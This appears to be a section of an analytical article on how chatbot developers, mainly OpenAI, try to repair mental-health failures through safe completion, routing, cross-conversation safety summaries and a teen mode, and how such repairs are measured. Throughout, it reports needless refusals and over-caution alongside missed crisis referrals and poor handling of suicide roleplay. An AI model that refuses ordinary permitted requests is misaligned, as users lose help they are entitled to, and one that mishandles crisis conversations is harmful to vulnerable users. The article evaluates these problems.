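Modern chatbots rarely mistake a question about killing weeds for one about murder, so the 2023 percentages are only of historical interest. Developers also have better examples to train on than plain refusals, such as the replies clinicians wrote for the October 2025 update to GPT-5. In one conversation OpenAI published, a user says aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests people to talk to.

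OpenAI reported no measure of over-caution in its addendum on that update. It did report a test of about 4,000 factual questions, on which accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Chance could explain part of these differences, and the update may have included changes unrelated to mental health.

### Helping with the safe part of a request

A developer can make each false alarm less harmful instead of reducing the number of false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an approach called *safe completion*, in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and answers the rest cautiously where it can.

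Suppose a user asks for help with a eulogy for a brother who died by suicide, and also asks exactly how the method works. A model trained only to refuse might decline the whole request. With safe completion, it would help with the eulogy and leave out the method. A grieving user and a suicidal one would get nearly the same reply, so mistaking one for the other would matter less. In the earlier example, if safe completion made each needless precaution a tenth as harmful, the break-even ratio would fall from 250 to 25.

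The approach is less useful when no single part of the request is unsafe. A manic user who wants help with a business plan may not ask for anything forbidden, and the danger may come from the enthusiasm of the reply as a whole.

The wording of a refusal also affects the user. Tang and Qian (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including mental health professionals and people who use language models for mental health support. They found that users experience a refusal in several phases: what they expected from the chatbot, how the refusal is worded, which resources it suggests, and what they do next. A judge that checks only whether the model was right to refuse does not assess most of these phases.

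*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that refusals informed by psychology scored higher on several aspects of quality, but warns that a warm refusal can make a chatbot seem to have therapeutic authority it lacks. For users already too attached to a chatbot, warmer refusals could improve the response but deepen the attachment.

### Sending difficult conversations to another model

With *routing*, a detector checks each message and passes the worrying ones to a safer model. The original model still handles everything else, so most ordinary conversations don't change. The safer model can be slower and more expensive because it handles few messages. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had re-routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

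The detector limits how much routing can achieve. Suppose the original model mishandles 50% of crisis conversations, the safer one mishandles 10%, and the detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The combined failure rate is then

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 12%.

Even if the safer model never failed, the overall failure rate would be 2.5%, because the detector does not send it 5% of crisis conversations. The detector also sends it 9,999 harmless conversations per million. If the safer model is over-cautious in 5% of those, it spoils about 500 conversations and fixes 38, which is about 13 spoiled for each one fixed. That is far better than the 250 in the first example, but the true figure may be higher, because the safer model may be over-cautious more often in the harmless conversations that the detector misclassifies.

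Routing also works poorly for dangers that build up slowly, because no single message may look worrying enough to trigger a switch to another model. Users attached to one model may notice and resent the change in personality.

### Carrying warning signs into later conversations

A user might tell ChatGPT on Monday that life isn't worth living, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask about the risks of a common medicine. Thursday's question is harmless on its own. To connect such conversations, OpenAI introduced *safety summaries* in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation, which ChatGPT can consider in later ones. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should remain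 relevant.

At the same time, OpenAI changed its policies and training to help the model notice warning signs that accumulate within one long conversation. It tested both changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations:

| Test | Reported improvement in safe replies | Lowest possible failure rate before the change |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 33% |
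| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 14% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 28% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 34% |

OpenAI gives no baseline, so the improvements are hard to interpret. The last column is based on reading "improved by 50%" as meaning that safe replies became 1.5 times as common. In that case, the old rate was at most 67%, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. A rise from 60% to 90% would remove three quarters of the failures, but a rise from 20% to 30% would remove an eighth. If OpenAI instead means that failures fell by half, the old rate of safe replies could have been anything.

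Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of challenging long conversations. The share of safe replies can't grow by half when it is already above 95%, so the May test was probably much harder or measured something else.

OpenAI also checked whether the summaries affected everyday chats. Replies remained "broadly comparable", and users had no meaningful preference between those written with and without the summaries. This check is appropriate, but it could easily miss a small problem. Suppose the summaries spoil 1% of ordinary replies and make no difference to the rest. Users would then prefer the version without summaries 50.5% of the time. A developer would need about 78,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it collected.

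A mistaken summary can also spread an error from one conversation to the next. A novelist who drafts a suicide scene might get cautious replies for days if the summary describes the character's feelings as the writer's own. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but these averages don't show how often a summary was badly wrong.

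### The estimated reductions in live traffic

The clearest claim that a repair helped real users is OpenAI's about its October 2025 update. OpenAI estimated that, compared with the August version of GPT-5, replies that fell short of its policies became 65% less common both in challenging mental health conversations and in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common where users showed signs of emotional reliance. The self-harm figure covers both the new model and additional safeguards, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from training.

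The reductions were smaller in live traffic than on OpenAI's hard tests for psychosis and mania (65% in live traffic, 89% on the tests) and for emotional reliance (about 80% and 94%). For self-harm, the reduction was slightly larger in live traffic (65%) than on the tests (61%).

The clinicians' grades support the claim that bad replies became less common, but not the size of the drop, because their baseline was GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates before and after the update, or the number of conversations used to calculate them. With 100,000 relevant messages a day, a 65% reduction could mean a drop from 50,000 bad replies a day to 17,500, or from 5,000 to 1,750.

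The judge's mistakes could make the reduction look either too small or too large. Suppose bad replies really fell from 10% of relevant conversations to 2%, an 80% reduction. A judge that caught them all but also flagged 2% of good replies would measure a fall from 11.8% to 4%, a 66% reduction. But if the new model fails in ways that OpenAI's taxonomies don't cover, the true reduction is smaller than the estimate.

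### How over-cautious are chatbots now?

We have no good public estimate of how often chatbots in 2025 and 2026 were over-cautious in conversations about mental health. Tang and Qian don't measure how often chatbots refuse needlessly, and the dataset in *Position* is too small to estimate a rate. OpenAI's measure of how helpfully GPT-6 Astra answers legitimate requests comes closer, though it isn't specific to mental health.

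This gap is odd, because over-caution is easier to measure than the failures developers are trying to repair. Harmless conversations about sadness, grief and stress are plentiful. A developer would need about 2,300 of them for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-caution from 1% to 2%. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500, still a tiny share of a day's traffic. Deciding which replies are too cautious is harder, since clinicians may disagree about whether a sad message calls for a helpline number.

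For each repair, a developer could publish this rate next to the failure rate. Readers could then put both into the break-even formula and decide whether the change was worthwhile. The everyday conversations in MentalHealthBench could help with this.

### Do repairs last?

Developers replace their models every few months, and a repair to one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. The new model may start from different parameters and train on a different mixture of examples, and changes that improve other behavior may interfere with the repair.

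The self-harm results with simulated users in OpenAI's August 2026 system card are an example. The June update of GPT-5.5 Instant had cut the share of bad replies from 14.8% to 3.3%. The share rose to 9.9% when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced that model about six weeks later, which undid a little under half of the improvement since GPT-5.3 Instant. However, OpenAI saw no matching increase among real users.

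Some such changes in scores are bound to be due to chance. The card compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor on 21 scores for forbidden content, images, users under 18 and simulated conversations. OpenAI calls three of the declines statistically significant: self-harm with simulated users, gore and forbidden sexual content. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference among 21 scores, equally likely to be a gain or a decline, so at least some of the three declines are probably real. OpenAI added a separate safeguard in ChatGPT to make up for the model's weaker performance on sexual content.

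A change can also be large without being statistically significant. On OpenAI's hard cases about eating disorders for users under 18, the failure rate fell from 36.5% to 19.2%, yet the company found no significant differences in the under-18 tests. If that finding covers the eating disorder cases, the test probably had fewer than about 50 independent conversations. With simulated users, the failure rate for emotional reliance more than tripled, from 1.1% to 3.9%, and OpenAI described the two models as largely comparable. With tests this small, a developer could undo much of a repair without noticing.

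Outside tests suggest that the larger improvements have lasted. Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes handled creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly. A model that accepts every request for fiction about suicide may help someone write a farewell note disguised as a story, but refusing them all would fail novelists, so a developer can't repair these cases simply by making the model more cautious.

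### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT switches people to this version automatically if they give an age in that range or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The version is a collection of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model.

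Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in all. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. It also scored below the required 95% on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines.

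This doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 98.7% on OpenAI's hard self-harm cases for under-18s, because a reply without a referral may not break the company's policy.

The institute says some protections got worse with the teen mode. Testing before and after gives stronger evidence than a single test, but OpenAI had also replaced ChatGPT's default model on August 6. Some of the decline may therefore come from the new model, which had done worse on self-harm in OpenAI's simulated conversations.

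Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parental alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects they depend on accumulated history. Waiting for repeated signs would reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time. The age estimate also failed on test accounts registered to adults, which never switched to the teen version even after the testers said they were 13.

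Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. That could be partly true of the alerts, since a new test account has none of a real teenager's history. The objection is weaker for the missed referrals, because a referral should depend mainly on what the user has just said. The institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

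The institute also rated ChatGPT high risk on transparency and accountability, and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version until it is safe. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI has since said it will cut practical information about weapons for under-18s and publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The weapons rule could make ChatGPT too cautious, for instance with a student doing history homework about a war. To let outsiders judge such repairs, the report would need to give failure rates before and after each change, the number of conversations behind them, and the rate of needless refusals in similar but harmless conversations.
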